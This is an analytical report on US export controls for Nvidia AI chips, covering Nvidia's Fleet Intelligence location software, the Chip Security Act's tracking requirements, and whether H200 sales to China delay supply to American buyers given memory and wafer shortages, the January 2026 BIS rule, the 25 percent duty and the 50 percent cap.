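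An inspector's count also goes out of date. In April, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to run tens of thousands of H100s. Any servers there had to be moved. Timed replies could have shown where they next came online, while an inspector would have had to search for them again.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country its chips were operating in. Customers who choose to use the product, called Fleet Intelligence, install a small open-source program on their servers. The program reads the chips' temperature, power use and other measurements and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. Tom's Hardware reports that Fleet Intelligence uses these readings and network delays to estimate where processors are. The software can't switch a chip off.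 In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026. It works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the two newer generations also support cryptographic attestation, which verifies that a chip is genuine and that its configuration hasn't been altered. If Hopper chips lack this, the software provides weaker evidence about the H100s and H200s in the Texas case.

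Nvidia then began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to join its partner program, as Megaspeed once had. Fleet Intelligence was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used it.

The requirement that Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 goes further and covers neoclouds anywhere outside the United States. They would use the software to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, but this doesn't by itself let BIS track the chips in real time. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), Nvidia didn't say when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying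 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no disclosed penalties, though Nvidia could withhold new chips from a company that refuses.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data center chips. That is only around 2 percent of the chips Epoch AI expects the company to make this year. The requirement also appears to leave out buyers that don't rent out computing power. "Company-1" in the Super Micro case claimed to be buying servers for its own use, so it might not have counted as a neocloud.

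### Independent tests

Independent engineers built a prototype that located a real H100 by timing its replies. The developers say "a small team of generalist software engineers" built it in a few weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act. Transformer reports that the demonstration used Google Cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that officials could rent many of the servers they need.

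Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed computer chips, said in 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. In November 2026 he said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, adds that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

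This evidence shows that the method can work when a chip's owner cooperates and the connection is decent. It doesn't show how often the test would wrongly fail chips that are where their owners say they are, across thousands of data centers, or how well the method would hold up against an owner with money and months to defeat it. Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits, so outsiders can't judge how accurate its checks will be.

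### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law (Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Two months later, a draft substitute gave the Commerce Department a year and let it accept audits or certifications instead (House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*).

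Congress's negotiators had not released the final defense bill by December 4, though Eastland reported that it could come within days and that the chip measures in it had changed little. The closest full text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered in June for the House version of the defense bill. If the final act follows that text and the president signs it in late December, the Commerce Department will face these deadlines:

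- July 2027 (210 days): report to Congress on which security mechanisms it plans to require, after studying their cost and consulting industry.
- September 2027 (270 days): publish proposed rules for comment.
- December 2027 (one year): issue a final rule and require a mechanism on every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers abroad.
- December 2028 (two years): assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms. The department may then take up to two more years to require any improvements.

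Under the amendment, a security mechanism can be periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, periodic statements from an American company or another reliable entity that all its chips are accounted for, timed replies to a trusted server, or another method that Commerce finds convincing. Commerce can choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Senator Warren said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to," but the amendment would let Commerce accept a yearly count instead.

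Chip designers, server makers and other exporters would have to make sure their products have whatever mechanism the department picks. A foundry such as TSMC would not have to do this for chips that another company designed. The requirement would not cover chips inside the United States or hardware that isn't meant for data centers. It would apply when a chip is exported or transferred, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already moved.

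The drafts differ most on reporting. Under the July 2025 draft, a license holder had to tell BIS promptly if it got "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The committee's March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. That duty is much stronger, because a company that gets no signal from a chip can't avoid reporting by saying it has no credible information. But under Huizenga's June text, the final rule only "may" include this duty. If that word stays, Commerce could require tracking without requiring anyone to report a missing chip.

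Commerce would also get the power to record where each exported chip is and who uses it, and to demand that information from anyone involved in selling or distributing it, but again it would not have to use this power. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, thinks this should be compulsory. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without saying that they should come at short notice. The criticism is fair, because companies can prepare for inspections they know about in advance, although the bill doesn't stop Commerce from ordering surprise visits.

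The secretary of commerce could waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress and a detailed analysis, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from Congress's budget office, estimates that the government would need about ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It also puts the bill's cost to private companies below $214 million a year, but that figure leaves out most of the costs that matter to Nvidia, so it doesn't show whether the act would be expensive for exporters. CBO doesn't count requirements attached to an export license as a mandate, so it included only the cost of supplying information for companies that don't need a license.

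Ten employees is also a small staff for following up on missing replies. If Commerce required timed replies from a million chips and 1 percent failed to reply each month for innocent reasons, there would be 10,000 cases to investigate. Sellers could resolve most of these by phone, but BIS has few officers abroad to visit the rest.

### Industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The prototype and Foster's account make "infeasible" hard to defend, though the objection that the requirements are untested still has some merit at scale. The trade associations want the technology validated worldwide before any law requires it, which the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, calls a Catch-22. In 2025 the associations also asked for a full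 review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. The June text comes close to that by requiring Commerce to study the options and consult the industry before it writes the rule.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argued against the 2025 bill, saying that chips would need extra components, power and processing, and that even a small loss of performance matters at scale. This would be a serious objection if the chips had to be redesigned, which can take two or three years, but the June amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute who used to write firmware at Intel, says that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. Research by IAPS suggests that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A chip that signs a short message now and then would lose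 no noticeable speed. The larger costs would come from investigating failed checks and from repairing or replacing equipment that can't answer.

The Center's most serious argument is that tracking could make chips less secure. The same chips go into American government systems, hospitals and banks, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might learn where sensitive machines are, or disable them. The group compares the mechanism to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in that feature the following year, and almost nobody adopted the chip.

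The comparison with the Clipper chip fits a remote off switch much better than a location check. The Clipper chip was built to give outsiders access to private messages, whereas a location check needs only a signed, timed reply. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that a chip can confirm its location this way without sending any other data. Software that answers outside requests still gives attackers another target, and operators have to trust that it does nothing else. Companies already accept a similar risk with the monitoring software they run in their data centers.

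The act may not forbid an off switch, so supporters should be careful about saying that it does. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June amendment says only that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would limit what a chip can do outside a permitted area. Congress therefore isn't ordering such controls, but it also isn't clearly stopping Commerce from requiring them under other powers. Foster, one of the act's sponsors, plans to introduce a bill next year under which advanced chips would need a license to operate, verified before they could connect. That is close to remote control, which makes the worry that tracking will lead to it plausible.

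### China's suspicion and foreign trust

The proposed tracking law appears to have been part of the reason Chinese officials raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips in 2025. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and argued that they should not have any. Locating a chip by timing its replies requires neither, but a Chinese buyer has little reason to trust an American company's description of what its firmware does. Nvidia can let customers inspect its open-source monitoring program, which may reassure them about the program but not about the chip itself.

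Chinese distrust could matter for the H200, though it matters less for the newest chips, which Chinese companies can't lawfully buy. Huizenga's amendment covers any controlled chip sent to a foreign country, with no general exception for licensed sales to China, so a lawfully sold H200 might have to carry a mechanism that the Chinese government objects to. Beijing has already been turning the H200 away, and the mechanism would give it another reason to do so.

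Nvidia has more to lose in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Critics of the act fear that governments there will see American chips as surveillance equipment and buy from Huawei instead. Some may, but Huawei can't yet make enough chips to fill many of those orders, and few of those customers would want slower chips to avoid a check that reveals only which country a chip is in. European cloud companies are more likely to ask what data leaves their buildings, who sees it and whether this complies with privacy law. The amendment directs Commerce to address privacy law when it writes the rule.

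Supporters think tracking could help American sales. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says that with verification "you can have your cake and eat it too". The June text asks Commerce to recommend where it could loosen export controls for chips that have a security mechanism. A Malaysian data center that now has to wait for a license might willingly install the software if it got its chips sooner, although the amendment doesn't promise faster access.

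## When a chip sold to China costs an American buyer

Senator Banks is right that some chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to American companies, but not all of them would have. It depends on which part was scarce when Nvidia ordered the chip and whether an American buyer could have used that part.

### Opportunity cost on a production line

The opportunity cost of using something scarce is what its owner gives up by not using it another way. A bakery whose oven is empty half the day gives up nothing by accepting an extra order of rolls. If the oven is full, each tray of rolls takes the place of a tray of bread, even if the bakery has plenty of flour.

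An AI accelerator needs silicon, memory and packaging, and then a server to go into. Production stops at whichever runs out first. To find out what an H200 for a Chinese buyer costs everyone else, one has to find the scarce input and ask what else it could have made:

newer chips given up per H200 = scarce input in one H200 ÷ scarce input in one newer chip

If the H200 doesn't use the scarce input, or if nothing is scarce, the answer is zero. The formula also assumes that the other inputs for the newer chip are easy to get, which isn't always true.

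### What was short in 2026

Four inputs could have limited the output of AI servers in 2026:

- leading-edge wafers
- advanced packaging
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM)
- server parts, including ordinary memory and substrates, the small circuit boards underneath packaged chips

The evidence is strongest for memory. On October 28, SK Hynix said it had sold all its output through 2029 of HBM and of DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built. 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026) adds that the company has long-term contracts with 14 large customers, usually for five years. But those contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so "sold" must include less firm promises. SK Hynix puts demand for HBM at about twice the supply, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026).

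Samsung has allocated all of its 2027 output of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory. It expects the shortage to worsen that year and last into 2028.

Spending more money can't quickly end the memory shortage. Samsung's head of memory sales, Jaejoong Kim, said that the next types of HBM need larger chips with more metal layers, so each wafer yields fewer of them. Samsung can move production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but then it makes less ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 and blames "the long lead time required to build new production facilities," according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026). Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that one of the company's new plants will cost $13 billion and won't open until 2030.

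These companies profit when customers believe in a shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts, but their sales suggest that the shortage is real. SK Hynix took in $78.3 billion in the third quarter, more than four times as much as a year earlier (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Investors are less sure that the shortage will last. Memory makers' shares had plunged shortly before SK Hynix's announcement, when China's CXMT said it was adopting a new design for its memory chips.

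The evidence on wafers and packaging is thinner. According to VectorShift's automated summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, the company named foundry capacity as a limit, along with memory, power and financing. A year later, Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, and the company attributed most of the increase to multiyear memory contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that $203 billion of the $390 billion falls in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027.

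Nvidia also announced a new packaging agreement with the Taiwanese company SPIL and substrate agreements with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Kinsus. This suggests Nvidia wants more packaging than TSMC will provide, but a company whose revenue doubles in a year would look for new suppliers anyway. Server parts were probably in short supply too, partly because servers need a lot of ordinary DRAM.

### What the H200 shares with newer chips

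| | H200 | Blackwell B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 4-nanometer class | 4-nanometer class, improved | 3-nanometer class |
| Large pieces of silicon | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 6 stacks of HBM3E | 8 stacks of HBM3E | 8 stacks of HBM4 |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-L |

The H200 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, use the same type of memory and closely related silicon. Their packaging differs because the B200 uses CoWoS-L, which joins two large pieces of silicon into one processor, but TSMC can convert some lines from one type of packaging to the other. Huang said in January 2025 that Nvidia would convert capacity this way as it moved to Blackwell. An H200 order can therefore compete with a Blackwell order at nearly every stage of production.

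The H200 competes less directly with Rubin, because Rubin can't use HBM3E and its 3-nanometer process runs on different lines. The two chips compete earlier, when a memory maker decides how much of a factory to give to each type of HBM. Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г* (2026) reports that HBM4 already brings in about 60 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue. A large new order for H200s would give Samsung a reason to keep more of its lines on HBM3E.

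### One H200 for China

In the simplest case, memory is the only limit on production. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3E and a B200 uses eight, so the memory in four H200s sold to China could have gone into three B200s for American buyers. The four H200s have a combined TPP of 63,328, compared with 108,000 for the three B200s. American buyers would therefore lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as the Chinese buyers gain.

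The newer B300 gives the same ratio. Its eight 12-layer stacks use as much memory as two H200s, whose stacks have eight layers each. The B300's TPP is 54,000, compared with 31,664 for two H200s. But the B300 gets that score on 4-bit numbers, which suit running models better than training them. At 8 bits, the American loss would be only slightly larger than the Chinese gain.

Memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed for running trained models, and the gap in memory speed is narrower. Three B200s read their memory at a combined 24 terabytes a second, 25 percent faster than four H200s, which read theirs at 19.2.

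If memory is plentiful and wafers are the limit, Nvidia gives up one B200 for every two H200s it makes, because a B200 needs two large pieces of silicon and an H200 needs one. The exchange is nearly even, since the B200 has about 14 percent more computing power than the two H200s combined.

In practice, memory and silicon may both be scarce, and then the memory calculation overstates the loss. Canceling four H200s frees enough memory for three B200s but enough silicon for only two, so unless Nvidia can get more wafers, it will have eight memory stacks left over. The ratio of 1.7 applies only when Nvidia has silicon and packaging to spare.

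If nothing is scarce, the American buyer loses nothing, because Nvidia can fill both orders.

The next table applies these ratios to the 600,000 H200s that Reuters says were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. It assumes that Nvidia made them all from new parts. The chips themselves are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. The last column uses Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia's output in 2026 will equal 23 million H100s, or about 63,000 a day.

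| Limiting input | B200s given up | H100 equivalents given up | Days of Nvidia's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 450,000 | 1.02 million | 16 |
| Wafers | 300,000 | 680,000 | 11 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen days of output is about 4 percent of a year's supply, which matters a good deal to a company waiting longest for chips but very little to the industry as a whole. The effect grows with the number of chips. Sellers asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million chips to China. If all of them were newly made H200s and memory supply limited production, other buyers would lose about a quarter of Nvidia's output for the year.

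### When American buyers can't use more chips

An American company that has no electricity for more chips loses nothing when a chip goes to China. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company's problem was power and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in. Nvidia has agreed to provide $105 billion of credit support for one data center campus in Ohio, which OpenAI will use under 20-year leases. This suggests that buildings and power are hard to get, since a chip company wouldn't need to provide that support if its customers could easily get both on their own.

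But the shortage of power doesn't affect every buyer. According to VectorShift's summary, Nvidia said customers were fully using the chips already installed, including the two generations before Blackwell. Large cloud companies put their first Vera Rubin systems to work in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). These companies must have had the power ready. If one buyer's building isn't finished, Nvidia can usually send the chips to another buyer whose building is.

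A shortage of power also makes newer chips more valuable. An H200 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000, so a data center with 100 megawatts for chips alone could run about 143,000 H200s or 100,000 B200s. The B200s would provide nearly 60 percent more computing power. A company with limited power may therefore replace its old chips with Blackwells such as the B200, even if it can't add any chips. It would have little use for an H200 that Nvidia didn't send to China, but it could use a Blackwell made from the same memory.

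Power shortages also limited Chinese buyers. Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s this summer, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, which may have been up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have the power to run them. If an H200 made from scarce parts sits unused in a Hong Kong warehouse, nobody benefits from it, and an American buyer has still waited longer for a chip.

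### Old stock and old production lines

The memory and silicon in a finished H200 can't be reused to make other chips, so when Nvidia sells one from stock to China, other buyers lose at most that one H200. Their loss is never larger than China's gain, and it is zero if nobody else wants the chip.

By the end of 2025, few buyers wanted Hopper chips such as the H200. Nvidia sold only about $2 billion of them in the quarter that ended that October. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock, that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026, and that Nvidia had asked TSMC about making more. Selling the chips in stock would have had little effect on American buyers, but making the other 1.3 million or so would have used a lot of memory.

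The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could all have come from that stock, but the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. At about $30,000 each, the price Chinese universities paid for restricted chips, they would have brought in $18 billion. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Chinese sales of all licensed Hopper products came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Earlier sales can't explain the difference, because American officials said in July that very few chips had been delivered. Either Nvidia still owned most of the chips or Reuters' sources gave too high a number.

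Old production lines are a similar case. If TSMC had lines that could make H200s and nothing else that anyone wanted, using them for China would not reduce anyone else's supply. That seems unlikely for 4-nanometer lines in 2026, because Blackwell chips use them too. At Samsung's foundry, large American AI customers are the main source of demand for the 4-nanometer process, according to CNews. The argument is somewhat stronger for the older version of packaging, though other companies' AI chips also use it.

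The question may be settled for now, because Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping H200s to anyone. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told CNBC this in November, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. If Nvidia resumed sales to China after using up its stock, it would have to take memory, silicon and packaging from newer chips.

### Whether Chinese money would increase supply

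Supply is nearly fixed for the next year, but over five years it depends on what companies invest. If Nvidia sold chips to China, it could spend the revenue on larger orders for memory and packaging, and its suppliers could build more factories. American buyers might eventually get more chips as a result.

The effect would be slow and probably small. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in profit in the quarter when it made $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, so it can already afford to help its suppliers. Kress has said Nvidia could pay suppliers in advance to help them expand faster. The suppliers aren't short of money either. Samsung is raising its investment by 62 percent this year, to $63 billion, and still expects a worse shortage next year. Construction time and difficult manufacturing are holding memory makers back, and an extra Chinese order wouldn't make building faster or manufacturing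 easier.

A Chinese market of $50 billion, Huang's estimate, would make more difference. That is about 11 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its current rate. If the market stayed open for years, memory makers could count on the demand and plan larger factories. They have reason to be careful because they overbuilt in earlier booms and lost money when prices fell. But Chinese orders are a poor basis for a ten-year investment because either government can cancel them, as both have shown in the past two years. A factory started today because of Chinese orders would also open around 2030, when SK Hynix expects the shortage to end anyway.

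In the short run, chip sales to China may also hurt someone other than an AI company. Memory makers are moving production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and Samsung's analysts expect worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10 percent in 2026. If extra orders for H200s made Samsung convert another line, the new HBM would leave less DRAM for phones and laptops. But converting a line takes time, and until then the H200 and the Blackwell compete for the same HBM stacks.

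### Why the cost shows up as a wait

In a simple market, a seller with too many orders raises its price until some buyers drop out. A Chinese order would then raise the price for everyone, including American buyers. Nvidia hasn't raised its prices that far. Kress said the company was honoring the prices in existing orders even though its own costs had gone up, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent this quarter as a result.

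When orders exceed supply at the current price, Nvidia has to decide who gets chips first, and it doesn't publish its rules for doing so. A customer with a long contract and a finished data center probably gets chips sooner than one without them. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, of which the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion. A sale to China is therefore unlikely to delay Microsoft's chips. It is more likely to delay delivery to a start-up or university without a contract, for example from March to April.

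This makes the cost hard to see, because it appears on no invoice and the company that waits doesn't know whose order went ahead of its own. Economists can't measure it from list prices either. Chinese resellers' prices show what happens when nobody holds the price down. Sen reports in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that in late October a server with eight H200s sold there for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips cost over 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million), more than five times its price in the Taiwan smuggling case. These prices overstate what an American buyer would pay to skip the queue, because they include payment for the smuggler's risk and are pushed up by Beijing's own import limits.

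Nvidia plans to raise prices in its next fiscal year, though it hasn't said by how much or for which products. Sales to China would then affect American buyers partly through higher prices instead of longer waits.

### Smuggled and rented chips come from the same supply

Smugglers buy from the same limited supply as everyone else. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the servers that went to China came from an allocation that legitimate customers were also waiting for.

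Smuggled and rented chips are often the same products that Americans want, so their effect on American buyers is easier to calculate than the H200's, which requires comparing memory stacks. When a Malaysian data center buys a B300 for a Chinese tenant, one fewer B300 is available to other buyers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organizations rent about 1 million H100 equivalents abroad, so renting has probably taken more supply from other buyers than licensed sales have.

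The November rule on remote access therefore also affects who gets chips. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data center revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Kress told investors that the rule would not affect revenue because of the large backlog of orders for chips such as Vera Rubin. She could be right only if other customers bought the chips. If a B300 costs about $40,000, Jefferies' range equals the price of 1.1 million to 1.6 million of them.

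Not all of those chips would go to Americans. Nvidia also sells to Europe, Japan and the Gulf, and American cloud companies put some of their chips in other countries. If other customers took the chips in proportion to what they buy now, the largest cloud companies, most of which are American, would get a little over half.

Chinese buyers who lose access to rented chips may also buy other Nvidia chips. Before the rule came out, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that Nvidia can sell without a license, for over $35 billion. Earlier cards in that line use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. If HBM limits supply, these orders do much less harm to American AI companies than the same money spent on H200s would. If wafers limit supply, ending Blackwell rentals while selling millions of these cards could leave American buyers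 little better off.

### Nvidia's claim that American customers don't wait

Nvidia has denied for over a year that Chinese sales delay its American customers. In September 2025 it rejected reports that making the H20 for China had reduced its supply of other chips. That December it said that licensed H200 sales would not affect its ability to supply the United States. The company has also had to make the claim formally, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants to certify that a sale to China won't cause "any delay in fulfilling any existing or new orders" for advanced chips from customers in the United States, allowing for normal lead times.

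The H200s that Nvidia has actually sold to China plausibly did not reduce the supply for American buyers. Nvidia had a large stock of them when the sales began, American demand for Hopper chips was low, and few arrived in China. At $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion of sales comes to only about 80,000 chips. Even if Nvidia had made all of them from new parts, they would have used at most about two days' worth of output.

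The claim that Chinese sales don't delay other buyers is much less plausible for the sales that Nvidia wanted to make. Kress said in November that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. She was reassuring investors that Nvidia would sell its chips whether or not Chinese customers could have them. But if other customers are waiting to buy everything that Chinese customers don't, then making a new chip for China makes one of them wait longer. For newly made chips, Nvidia can't claim both that Chinese sales delay no one and that losing those sales costs it nothing because other customers are waiting.

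Even when Nvidia delivers a chip to an American customer on the promised date, that date might have been earlier without the Chinese orders. Nvidia could answer that the customer hasn't suffered a delay, because normal lead times already include a long wait. It could also argue that the chips its Chinese customers lose aren't always the ones its American customers want. This is true of H200s from old stock, but not of Blackwells in Malaysian data centers.

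Nvidia can easily meet Huang's standard that Americans should get the newest chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. But even if the company sold a million H200s to China and several million Blackwells to American buyers, an American start-up might still wait an extra month for its servers.

Nvidia's order books would show whether chip sales to China have reduced or delayed supply to American buyers. They record when each customer ordered, what delivery date Nvidia promised, and which chips used the memory that arrived between those dates. Neither Nvidia nor BIS has published the data behind the company's certifications.

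## Which chips may be sold to China, and the rules meant to protect American supply

A rule that BIS put into force on January 15, 2026 requires Nvidia to certify that its sales to China don't delay orders from American customers. Congress has tried twice to go further. In 2025 the Senate voted to give American buyers priority, but negotiators dropped the provision. In 2026 members of both parties proposed a law barring some sales, and it was close to passing by early December.

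### What the January rule allows

The rule requires a chip to have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so close to the limit that officials presumably set the limit to allow it. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

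A chip under both limits gets case-by-case review only if the seller certifies several things to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and supplies supporting data:

- Sales to China won't delay any order from a customer in the United States for any of the seller's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
- The sales won't divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
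- China's purchases of the chip won't exceed 50 percent of what American customers have received.
- The buyer isn't a military or intelligence user and won't give such users remote access.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The protection for American buyers covers only chips for use in the United States. If Microsoft ordered Blackwell chips for a data center in Malaysia and a Chinese order delayed them, the seller could still truthfully sign the required certification.

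The seller must also describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller has to verify that it won't pass the parameters of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba has a large cloud business and publishes the parameters of many of its models. Taken literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model it trained on licensed H200s. It is hard to see how BIS would enforce this once the chips were in China.

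### The 25 percent duty

When Trump allowed H200 sales, he also wanted the government to get a quarter of the money. Legally, this is an import duty, although the Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes it as a 25 percent cut of the revenue. Trump imposed the duty by proclamation the day before the rule took effect, using Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

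The chips subject to the duty include those with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory speed of at least 4,500 gigabytes a second, according to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. That band closely matches the H200. The duty also applies to products that contain such a chip (EY, 2026), so putting the chips into servers first doesn't avoid it.

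The United States could not charge a duty on an H200 flown from Taiwan to Shanghai, because the chip would never pass through American customs. The January rule therefore offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and applications to ship from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. The laboratory test must also take place in the "customs territory" of the United States. This appears to rule out testing in a foreign trade zone, which the law treats as outside that territory for customs duties.

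The United States ordinarily refunds almost all of the duty on imported goods that are later exported, a refund called drawback. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation in the Federal Register, denies drawback for these chips. It also exempts chips for American data centers, start-ups, research, repairs and public agencies, among other uses, from the duty. The duty therefore falls almost entirely on chips imported for re-export.

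A seller that declared a value of $20,000 for each chip would owe $5,000 a chip, or $2.5 billion on half a million chips. Actual receipts must be far smaller. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, so the duty on them was at most about $600 million. It was probably less, because the sales figure covers all licensed Hopper products, according to Financial Express, and the weaker ones fall outside the band that covers the H200.

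CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts the government's share at 15 percent of revenue. Nvidia agreed to that share for the H20 in August 2025, before Trump allowed sales of the H200.

*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that critics have questioned whether the duty is legal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the duty looks much like one, since the chips land in the United States only because another rule makes them stop there. The national security argument is also strange. The proclamation says that importing these chips threatens the country when the imports don't help build up the American technology supply chain, but the chips subject to the duty leave for China within weeks.

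The duty gives American buyers a slight advantage. If Nvidia charged everyone $20,000 a chip and paid the duty itself, it would keep $15,000 from a Chinese customer and $20,000 from an American one. But Chinese buyers who can't get enough chips will pay the difference, so the duty probably helps the Treasury more than it helps American buyers get servers. It also gives Beijing a reason to refuse the chips, since Chinese companies would be paying a tax to a rival government.

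### What the 50 percent cap restrains

In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the cap in units, as half of the "total product shipped" to American customers. The binding text uses total TPP instead, which gives the same limit for a single model. More importantly, it counts American shipments from the day the chip first went on sale to the day of the application.

Suppose Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers by the end of 2025. China could buy half that number, 500,000. If Americans then moved to Blackwell and bought only 100,000 more H200s in 2026, China's limit would rise to 550,000. A cap that counted only 2026 sales would have allowed 50,000. China's limit would not fall even if Americans stopped buying H200s.

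The cap therefore allows the most sales to China for chips that sold well in the United States, even if Americans no longer want them. Khawam reports that the cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200 equivalents, which implies American shipments of about 1.8 million. By May, BIS had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, which is close to the maximum if the estimate is right.

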